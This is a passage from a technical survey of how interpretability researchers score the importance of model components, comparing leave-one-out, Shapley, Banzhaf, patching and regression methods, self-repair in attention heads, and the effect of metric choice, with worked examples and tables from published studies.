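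*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar case in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14. Leave-one-out scores each agent 0, while an equal Shapley split gives each about 4.67. The paper excludes redundant teams like this from its standard test, partly because leave-one-out would fail on them for reasons unrelated to task difficulty. The choice is reasonable, but it will tend to make the scoring rules look more alike than they are.

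The scores also depend on how a researcher divides the system into components. If A, B and D count as one component, all four rules give it 12 and rank C last. Zheng and colleagues point out that no theory settles how to divide a model's inputs, so one researcher may score words and another word fragments. Their test is whether a merged component's score equals the sum of its parts' separate scores. Banzhaf values pass this test for pairs, and A and B merged score 6, the sum of their separate values. The test fails when three components are merged, since the separate scores of A, B and D add up to 9 but their merged score is 12.

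### Patching chooses a coalition too

Noising one component is leave-one-out scoring with a particular replacement value. The other components work normally, including those that respond to the change, as they do in $v(N\setminus\{i\})$.

Denoising one component resembles first-in scoring, except that components after the restored one recompute their outputs from a partly repaired input. In $v(\{i\})$, every other component outputs its replacement value regardless of its input. Suppose head X finds the answer and a later head Y copies it to the output. In a denoising run, restoring X lets Y copy the right answer, so X gets credit. Under strict first-in scoring, Y stays at its replacement value and X gets no credit. To obtain a strict first-in score by patching, a researcher would have to hold every other component at its corrupted activation.

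### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, is the main documented reason these rules disagree in trained language models. Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in the IOI circuit in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues summarise the later work. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation and named it the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses less when the heads promoting that token are removed. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They judged self-repair to be noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

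In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main heads that copy the correct name on IOI lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Leave-one-out therefore underrates both groups, because the backups compensate when the main heads are removed and contribute little when the main heads are present.

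To test whether the rise in the backups' output helps preserve the behaviour, the paper removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the repair.

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are active all along. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict, true or false. The team moved these core neurons in steps along the $\lambda$ scale, from the normal activation at +1 to the partner statement's activation at −1, and measured what each of 81 later directions (neurons or other fixed patterns that a component writes) contributed at each step. The nearly linear responses count against a switch, which would show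 a flat response and then a rise. Each line has the form

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly direction $r$ depends on the core. For 68 of the 81 directions, $\gamma_r$ differed reliably from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 *counterweights*. They push against the core in the intact model, and removing the core's signal removes the push.

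Lines fitted at three steps predicted two intermediate steps fairly well, with $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The team acknowledges that another smooth curve might fit equally well. It also chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among them is little evidence about components in general. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

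The coalition rules disagree even if this account is right. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 units and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core adds. The output is 2 with both, 4 with only the core, and 0 without the core. The core scores 2 under leave-one-out, 4 under first-in, and 3 under both Shapley and Banzhaf. The counterweight's contribution depends on the core, which is enough to create an interaction even though nothing in this system switches on.

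### Remove the main heads first

If the main heads conceal the backups, a researcher can remove the main heads and then score everything else. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into an algorithm, CoAx, which needs a known set of primary components to start from:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
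4. With the primary set still absent, remove each candidate again and measure how far the logits move from the new starting point.
5. Subtract the movement in step 2 from the movement in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a movement is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token. The method doesn't require correct answers because it measures any change in the output.

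The subtraction matters because a head can have a large effect in step 4 if it was important all along. Step 2 alone can't separate a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because removing either one in that step changes nothing.

On IOI, the paper supplied the three main heads and ranked the other 141, which included the eight known backups. It scored each ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

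| Replacement value | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

CoAx has the highest AUC with every replacement value, and its AUC varies much less between them. However, this table alone doesn't show that the coalition matters more than the replacement value, because CoAx both removes the primary set before scoring heads and compares two coalitions. With zero ablation, removing the primary set first raises the AUC from 0.603 to 0.758, about as much as switching single ablation from zeros to means. The rest of the gain comes from comparing the two coalitions.

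The result depended on which heads were removed as well as on the amount of damage. When other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, were removed, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Rescaling of the residual stream doesn't explain the result either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 with the normalisation held fixed.

Because only eight of the 141 heads count as correct, the CoAx ranking could reach an AUC of 0.941 with only four of the eight backups in its top eight heads and six in its top twenty. A much simpler method, co-activation, reached 0.93 by ranking heads by how closely their output strength rises and falls with that of the main heads in the intact model. This shows that backups can be found without ablation, which is consistent with the argument about dormant backups because that argument concerns information about one head at a time. However, the heads chosen by co-activation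 were a worse match for the backups in a later test that removed them and compared the effects.

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The rank correlation between CoAx scores and an independent measure of repair was positive in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but it averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by CoAx completed a circuit for repeating sequences better than random heads did. They outperformed a stronger control, the next most typical induction heads, in five of the eight.

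### Fitting scores to random removals

CoAx works for someone who already knows the primary set. For a system with no known circuit, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, propose a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It removes a random subset of components, always the same fraction $\alpha$ of the total, and records the model's output on one example. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which components were present:

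$$f(S)\approx b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is component $i$'s score. In most experiments, the output was the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any incorrect class, and removal meant setting a component's weights to zero.

This regression is another way of choosing coalition weights. If each component were absent independently with probability $\alpha$, the best-fitting $w_i$ would be component $i$'s average effect on the coalitions drawn this way. At $\alpha=0.5$ that average is the Banzhaf value, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches leave-one-out. COAR fixes the number of absent components instead of drawing each one independently, which makes little difference when there are thousands of components. But because that number is fixed, the intercept $b$ can offset a constant added to every coefficient, so only the differences between scores are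 meaningful.

To check the scores, Shah and colleagues removed new random subsets and correlated the predicted outputs with the real ones.

| Model and data | Share removed when fitting | Correlation, by share removed when testing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

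ResNet-18 is a small image classifier, and Phi-2 is a Microsoft language model. In all three cases, predictions are worst for the largest removals. For a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, the team fitted one set of scores at 5% removal and another at 10%. The first set predicted small removals better and the second large ones, as one would expect if a component's contribution depends on how much else is missing.

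When 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters were absent, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs. Adding up leave-one-out effects gave 0.34, the best result among four alternatives to COAR. This is strong evidence that the effects of single removals predict the effects of joint removals poorly. The test doesn't show that leave-one-out is inaccurate for single removals, because it used subsets drawn in the same way as COAR's training data.

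COAR can also miss redundancy almost as badly as leave-one-out. In the four-component example, A matters only if both B and D are absent, so its score under independent removal is $12\alpha^2$.

| Chance that each other component is absent | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (leave-one-out) | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 50% (Banzhaf) | 3 | 3.5 |
| 54% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
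| 100% (first-in) | 12 | 3.5 |

A still looks almost worthless at the 5% and 10% settings that Shah and colleagues used for image classifiers. The Shapley value, 4, is the average of $12\alpha^2$ over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the same kind of regression on ten models that answer questions about pictures. They first disabled heads one at a time. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in logits. A regression on joint removals explained at least 77% of the variance on average in every model. Ranking heads by this regression recovered most of the performance with fewer heads than ranking them by single removals.

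They suggest that self-repair may hide the effects of individual heads. The good linear fit points at least partly to a simpler explanation, because if a job is spread evenly over many heads, each has a small effect even when none compensates for another. But they also found that far more heads had to be disabled to destroy the behaviour than restored to recover it, and that the difference grew with model size, which is the pattern spare heads would produce.

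### Does halving a component give the same scores as zeroing it?

Shah and colleagues also varied the removal procedure, halving the activations of the chosen components in ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them. COAR's predictions correlated with the actual results at above 0.75 on average for most removal fractions between 1% and 40%. The scores from halving were similar to those from zeroing, as measured by cosine similarity, and also predicted the effects of zeroing.

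In this network, the choice between halving and zeroing mattered little once the coalitions were random. This is a mild test, because both procedures move each activation towards the same point and differ only in how far they move it. Using means instead of zeros would move activations in different directions, as it did for heads P and Q. A few components with very large scores can also produce a high cosine similarity, so the result doesn't show that the two procedures rank most components alike.

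### Explaining variation or dividing a total

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, argue that random removal and Shapley weighting are suited to different questions. Under product sampling, where each component is present independently of the others, the variance of the output splits exactly into separate parts for single components, pairs, triples and so on. A researcher can then measure how much of the model's behaviour an additive description captures.

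Regression can also produce Shapley values, but a coalition of size $s$ out of $K$ components then needs a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{K}{s}\,s\,(K-s)}$$

The Shapley formula gives more weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. If one component is present, another is therefore more likely to be present too, and the variance no longer splits into separate parts. However, the Shapley values add up to the difference in the metric between the intact system and the empty one.

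In the four-component example, when each component is present half the time, C accounts for 16% of the variance in performance and A, B and D for 12% each. The remaining 48% comes from interactions, so no list of four scores describes this system well. Shapley values, by contrast, divide the full 15.5 units among the four components and don't show that an additive description fails.

Real systems can be much more additive than this one. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features at one layer and token position and kept or removed each at random. Across three models and six tasks, an additive fit missed 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance for the median prompt. But these features can't feed into one another, and most of the measurements came from fairly late layers, where little computation remains to combine them. For a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, the share missed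 was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. When the team added 16 steering directions spread over different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an additive fit missed 64% of the variance in accuracy. Heads throughout a network are more like those steering directions than like features at one position, so their effects may not add up.

### Cost and damage

Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values need a run for every coalition, which is impossible for all but the smallest systems. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the approximate number of runs per prompt is:

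| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 145 |
| CoAx with three primary heads | 284 |
| Shapley from 1,000 random orders | 144,000 |
| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf | $2\times10^{43}$ |

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds on estimates from random orders can be loose. The compute needed for regression depends on how many subsets the researcher draws. Shah and colleagues drew 100,000 for ResNet-50, more than four times the number of runs that leave-one-out requires. With a fifth as many subsets, their regression method, COAR, still predicted better than leave-one-out and used slightly less compute.

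Some researchers accept a rougher ranking to reduce the number of runs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) studies a system in which one language model passes internal information to another. The paper scores 1,152 heads from 200 runs, each with a random 5% or so of the heads removed. Two hundred measurements can't determine 1,152 coefficients on their own, so the paper uses the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Each head was absent from only about ten runs, and the paper treats the result as a heuristic for ranking heads.

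Large removals can also push a model far from normal operation, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 1% of the components in ResNet-18 did little harm, while zeroing 15% greatly reduced the accuracy of both ResNets. A vision transformer tolerated 15% much better. Shah and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 10% or below so that the damaged model would still resemble the original. Banzhaf scoring removes about half the components in almost every run, and Shapley scoring puts about half its weight on coalitions with more than half the components missing. Scores from such runs may describe how a broken model behaves. The choice of replacement value may also matter more in these runs, as it seemed to for the smallest of Senthil Kumar's circuits.

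Gentler removals help with this problem. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed feature, the additive description improved in eight of nine cases. But gentle or rare removals are also less likely to trigger the backups. If each head in GPT-2 small has a 5% chance of being absent, the three main IOI heads are all absent in only one run in 8,000. At 50%, all three are absent in one run in eight, but those runs also lack about 70 other heads, including an average of four of the eight backups.

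## How does the metric change which components look important?

The metric reduces a model's thousands of output logits to the single number used to compute an importance score. Two researchers can remove the same head in the same way, with the same other heads active, and still rank it differently because one measures a logit difference and the other a probability.

### Six metrics and their blind spots

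Let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$, $r$ the correct answer and $r'$ a chosen wrong answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. We write $P_k$ for the intact model's probabilities and $p_k$ for the altered model's.

| Metric | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_r-z_{r'}$ | Changes shared by both answers, and changes to all other tokens |
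| Probability | $p_r$ | Most changes in the logits when $p_r$ is already near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | $\log p_r$ | Most changes when $p_r$ is already near 1 |
| Loss against labels | $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token the dataset marks as right | The same as log-probability |
| KL divergence from the full model | $\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/p_k)$ | Whether a change helps or harms |
| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ ranks first, otherwise 0 | Changes that do not alter which answer ranks first |

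All six describe the output of one version of the model, whereas some tests grade a whole ranking of components at once.

The logit difference equals $\log p_r-\log p_{r'}$, because the probabilities' shared denominator cancels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the same point about losses. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component that writes +1 in favour of "Mary" raises the logit difference by about 1 whatever the other components write. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

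The logit difference can also rise when a patch breaks the model. Suppose it is 5 on the clean run and −5 on the corrupted run. A patch that leaves every token equally likely brings it to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports each answer's log-probability alongside the logit difference, so readers can see which answer's probability changed.

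Accuracy commonly requires the correct answer to outrank either every token in the vocabulary or only the listed alternatives. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured both versions on IOI. OLMoE, an open language model, ranked the correct name above the other name on 99.6% of prompts, but above every other token on only 58.6%, because words such as "the" or punctuation marks often ranked higher.

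### A steady loss and an occasional large one

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 6 on every prompt. Removing component U lowers the difference by 3 on every prompt. Removing component W lowers it by 8 on 30% of prompts and has no effect on the rest.

With only two answers, the probability of the correct one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit difference. It is 0.998 when $d$ is 6, 0.953 when $d$ is 3 and 0.119 when $d$ is −2. Removing U therefore lowers the probability by 0.045 on every prompt. Removing W lowers it by 0.878 on 30% of prompts, an average of 0.26 over all prompts. The table shows the average damage under each metric, both for this model and for a less confident one whose logit difference starts at 2.

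| Metric | U, starting at 6 | W, starting at 6 | U, starting at 2 | W, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Probability | 0.045 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Log-probability or loss | 0.046 | 0.64 | 1.19 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence | 0.039 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

In the confident model, only the logit difference ranks U first. U has almost no effect on the other metrics because the probability is saturated (so close to 1 that halving the logit difference barely changes it). In the less confident model, probability and accuracy also rank U first, although neither component's effect on the logits has changed. Log-probability and KL divergence still rank W first. The drop in log-probability and the KL divergence both grow without limit as the correct answer becomes less likely, so a few cases where it becomes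 very unlikely can outweigh many moderate losses.

The scores also depend on how a researcher averages the changes. If the score is the average *squared* change in logit difference, as in Guo and colleagues' index, U scores 9 and W scores 19.2.

A researcher who wants to know what the model computes on a typical prompt has good reason to study U. An engineer who wants to delete one component from the confident model should delete U, because the model would still answer every prompt correctly, whereas without W it would get 30% of them wrong. The logit difference is therefore a poor metric for choosing which component to delete from that model, even though it follows the model's internal arithmetic most closely.

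Accuracy can also create an interaction that doesn't exist in the logits. Suppose the logit difference is −1 without either of two components, and each component adds 3.5. Their effects are additive, so the difference is 2.5 with either one and 6 with both. But the model is correct with at least one component, so accuracy makes the pair look like an OR gate. Leave-one-out scoring then gives each component zero, and a researcher could mistake the result for self-repair.

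### Components that work against the right answer

Some components make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads that do this in the IOI circuit and named them negative name movers. Xu found a stronger case in Pythia 1B, on prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. Removing five heads together raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 percentage points.

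A component that hurts the model's performance can score differently on correctness and fidelity. Loss against labels measures correctness, which is how well the altered model does the task. KL divergence from the full model measures fidelity, which is how closely the altered model's output matches the original's. Suppose the intact model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.2, and removing a component raises this to 0.8. The loss falls by 1.39, so the component scores −1.39. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.83, so the component scores +0.83 and looks important, just as a helpful one would.

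Heimersheim and Nanda explain that Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence for testing circuits because it penalises a departure from the full model in either direction, so leaving out harmful heads no longer makes a circuit look better. However, KL divergence is also affected by changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability between two punctuation marks.

In patching experiments, a further problem arises when a researcher measures only how far the output has moved from the corrupted run. An edge can score highly by moving the output away from both the corrupted run and the clean one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which traces how an added vector changes whether a model refuses requests, corrects for this with a directional version:

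$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{corrupted}}\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p)$$

The value is high only when the output is closer to the clean run than to the corrupted one. In that study, it performed about as well as the logit difference.

KL divergence can also fail numerically. In theory, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but Wu and colleagues found that computers often round very small values down to zero, which makes the divergence infinite. They saw this in Pythia-160M.

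### Dividing by the clean–corrupted gap

Patching studies often report the share of performance that a patch restores:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the metric, and $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean value. Averaging over prompts and then dividing every component's effect by the same positive gap leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing each prompt's effect by its own gap before averaging can change the ranking. The IOI circuit's scores changed when Miller and colleagues averaged percentages instead of logit differences.

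A small gap between the clean and corrupted runs magnifies measurement error. If the gap is 0.1 and the patched value is off by 0.05, $R$ is off by 50 percentage points. A negative gap is worse, because dividing by it makes a helpful effect look harmful.

Researchers handle small gaps in several ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards prompt pairs with small gaps, leaving 229 of 256 pairs on one task. This makes $R$ more stable but limits the dataset to pairs on which the corruption had a clear effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) keeps all its prompts, averages the numerator and the denominator separately, then divides one average by the other. It also checks that the average gap stays positive each time it resamples the prompts.

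Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, divide by the gap separately for each example and confirm that it is never smaller than 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.01 would pass the check and multiply any error by 100. Their choice of examples probably protects better, because they kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. The two runs therefore favour different answers, so the gap is unlikely to be tiny.

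Normalising does not put different metrics on a common scale. Suppose there are two possible answers, with a logit difference of 6 on the clean run and −6 on the corrupted run. The same patch then restores a different share under each metric:

| Logit difference after the patch | Share of logit difference | Share of probability | Share of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 33% | 12% | 65% |
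| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 67% | 88% | 98% |

A patch can restore 65% of the log-probability and still leave the model preferring the wrong answer. A component that scores 0.65 in one study may therefore have had a smaller effect than one that scores 0.5 in another study with a different metric.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda (2023) believed their paper, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2024, was the first systematic study of these choices. All their experiments used denoising.

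| Task | Model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower | GPT-2 XL, with further tests on GPT-2 large and GPT-J | 145 pairs |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 500 |
| Greater-than: completing "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 300 |
| Completing Python documentation | A four-layer attention-only model | 200 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | 200, minus those the model got wrong |

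They corrupted prompts in two ways. The first added Gaussian noise to the key tokens' vectors, at the level used in Meng and colleagues' factual-recall experiment. The second, token replacement, swapped the key tokens for similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They compared logit difference, probability and KL divergence, and measured KL divergence by how much closer a patch brought the output to the clean run's. This measure is negative when a patch moves the output further away, so it can identify harmful heads.

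In IOI, they corrupted the third name, which repeats an earlier one. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the table, "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Corruption | Metric | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
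| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The choice of metric affected the results for only one of seven heads with token replacement, but four of nine with noise. Every combination of corruption method and metric missed heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three main heads that copy the correct name.

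The probability metric missed head 11.10 because a probability can't fall below zero. After token replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of −0.027. Noise left the correct name at 0.13, so harmful heads could lower it further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither negative name mover, while the logit difference still detected both.

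The metric mattered more when only the first two names were replaced. Logit difference detected all three main name-copying heads and both negative ones, KL divergence detected the three copying heads, and probability detected only one of the five, head 9.9.

On the other tasks, changing the metric usually kept the strongest heads on the list but often removed weaker ones. In the documentation model, heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared at the prompt's last token under every combination of metric and corruption method, and they usually had the largest effects. Using the logit difference added two more heads at that token with token replacement and five more with noise. On the greater-than task, only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared in all six lists.

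In the greater-than task with noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful when measured by logit difference but helpful when measured by probability or KL divergence. Probability was the total probability of all later years, and logit difference was the summed logits of later years minus those of earlier ones. Summing logits gives a very unlikely year as much weight as a likely one, so a head could lower the logit difference while making the likeliest correct years more probable. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation.

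In factual recall, changing the metric reversed whether the subject's last token or its middle tokens looked more important. The experiment restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle ones.

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
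| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is the removal procedure, the subject's last token matters more than the middle tokens if the metric is probability, but less if the metric is logit difference. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability when they argued that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts at the subject's last token.

The corruption method also affected the results for layers. At the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 under both metrics, two to five times as high as with token replacement. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, token replacement produced the sharper peak, so neither method consistently exaggerates peaks. A metric from an earlier arithmetic study by Stolfo and colleagues gave an extremely sharp peak with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the metric's denominator, the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run, which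 was often tiny.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task. On clean indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise was added, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

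Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement, or noise when no suitable replacement tokens exist. For the metric, they prefer the logit difference, consider KL divergence reasonable and advise against probability. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn and patching single layers before trying groups. In most cases, patching several layers together gave peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects.

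Their case for the logit difference depends partly on their view that a head that raises the logits of all names equally shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit. This is a judgement about the task, and someone asking why the model outputs "Mary" at all would want that head included. The lists of detected heads also exaggerate some small differences between metrics, since a head just above the threshold under one metric can fall just below it under another.

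### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Xu compared accuracy and logit difference in three models with about a billion active parameters, removing groups of heads by replacing their outputs with their means. In OLMoE, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name in IOI cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing five name-copying heads cut accuracy by 18 points. In OLMo 1B, removing five heads chosen for greater-than cut the logit difference by 1.98 from about 5, but accuracy by only 0.6 points. The repeated-name and greater-than results resemble U in the worked example, where a large loss of margin left the answers unchanged.

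Xu concludes that OLMoE has one mechanism that picks the winning token and another that sets its margin, but the results may have a simpler explanation. The logit difference compares only the two names, whereas accuracy here requires the correct name to have a higher logit than every other token, and in OLMoE the main competing tokens are not names. Heads that lower the repeated name's logit would then change the logit difference without changing accuracy.

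On the greater-than task, accuracy and logit difference appear to rank two groups of heads in the same model in opposite orders. Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and the logit difference by 2.21, while removing five heads chosen for the task lowered them by 4.6 points and 2.33. But the accuracy gap of 1.4 points is seven prompts out of 500, and the groups differ in size, so the order could easily be chance. The set-up also calls for caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct IOI name on only 57% of prompts, against the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

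Other recent comparisons found that the metric had little effect. Wu and colleagues repeated some of their circuit experiments with KL divergence and reached the same conclusions. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with the similarity of the model's internal activations to a reference vector, and the two metrics highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons. However, both metrics measure a return to the original behaviour, so they are less likely to disagree than accuracy and logit difference are.

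Importance scores change most when researchers switch from comparing the likelihoods of listed options to scoring an answer the model writes. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the likelihoods of the answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the model had to write its answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between classification tests and written answers in mathematics and code.

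Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that multi-step reasoning needs the model's full depth. But a written answer also gives a damaged model more chances to fail. If removing a layer leaves the model with a 99% chance of choosing an acceptable token at each step, and one bad token ruins the answer, a 200-token answer will succeed only 13% of the time. The deep layers could matter for reasoning, for avoiding errors over a long text, or for both.

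### Answers longer than one token

Logit difference compares single tokens, so researchers have to adapt it when answers are longer. Some use the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names. This fails if two answers begin with the same token. A model that splits numbers into digits starts both 25 and 27 with "2", so the logit difference is zero whichever component a researcher removes.

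Niu and colleagues avoid this by scoring the whole answer. They feed the model each candidate answer token by token and add up the log-probabilities:

$$S(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid \text{input},\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The metric is the score of the original answer minus the score of the alternative, which for single-token answers is the ordinary logit difference. The paper uses it to study how two models that process images read values from bar charts. When a bar's height had changed, restoring the area around its top recovered 78% to 94% of the gap, while restoring its unchanged body recovered 33% to 49%. The paper doesn't compare this ranking with one based on first tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how often scoring only the first token would mislead. The method also supplies the earlier tokens of each answer, so it doesn't test whether the model would have written them.

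Some behaviours have no single right answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a hidden Latin phrase. The metric was the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. By this measure, the last MLP block accounted for about 62% of the effect and no early head accounted for more than about 3%. As in the greater-than task, the average gives unlikely words the same weight as likely ones.

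*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) lets the patched model write a complete answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and a program then checks whether the answer follows a given instruction. This metric is the closest to what a user would notice, but it is slow, and as with accuracy, a patch that almost restores the right behaviour scores nothing. Complete answers can also be scored for qualities other than correctness, which can change the ranking. In a team of AI agents, a ranking by accuracy can reverse when the metric is ethics.

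## What happens when all three choices are varied in one system of AI agents?

Lu and colleagues varied the removal procedure, the coalition distribution and the metric in teams of language-model agents. Each component is a whole agent with its own role, instructions and tools. A team of six agents has only 64 coalitions, so a researcher can run them all and compute exact Shapley values, which is impossible for the attention heads of even a small transformer.

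A transformer still produces an output when a head is missing, but a team of agents may stop working without the agent that hands out the tasks. In *HiveMind*, a study of seven agents that trade shares, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a score of zero to any coalition that cannot pass market data through to the agent that places the trades, so only 49 of the 128 coalitions need to run. Lu and colleagues object that these zeros mix up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

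### The design

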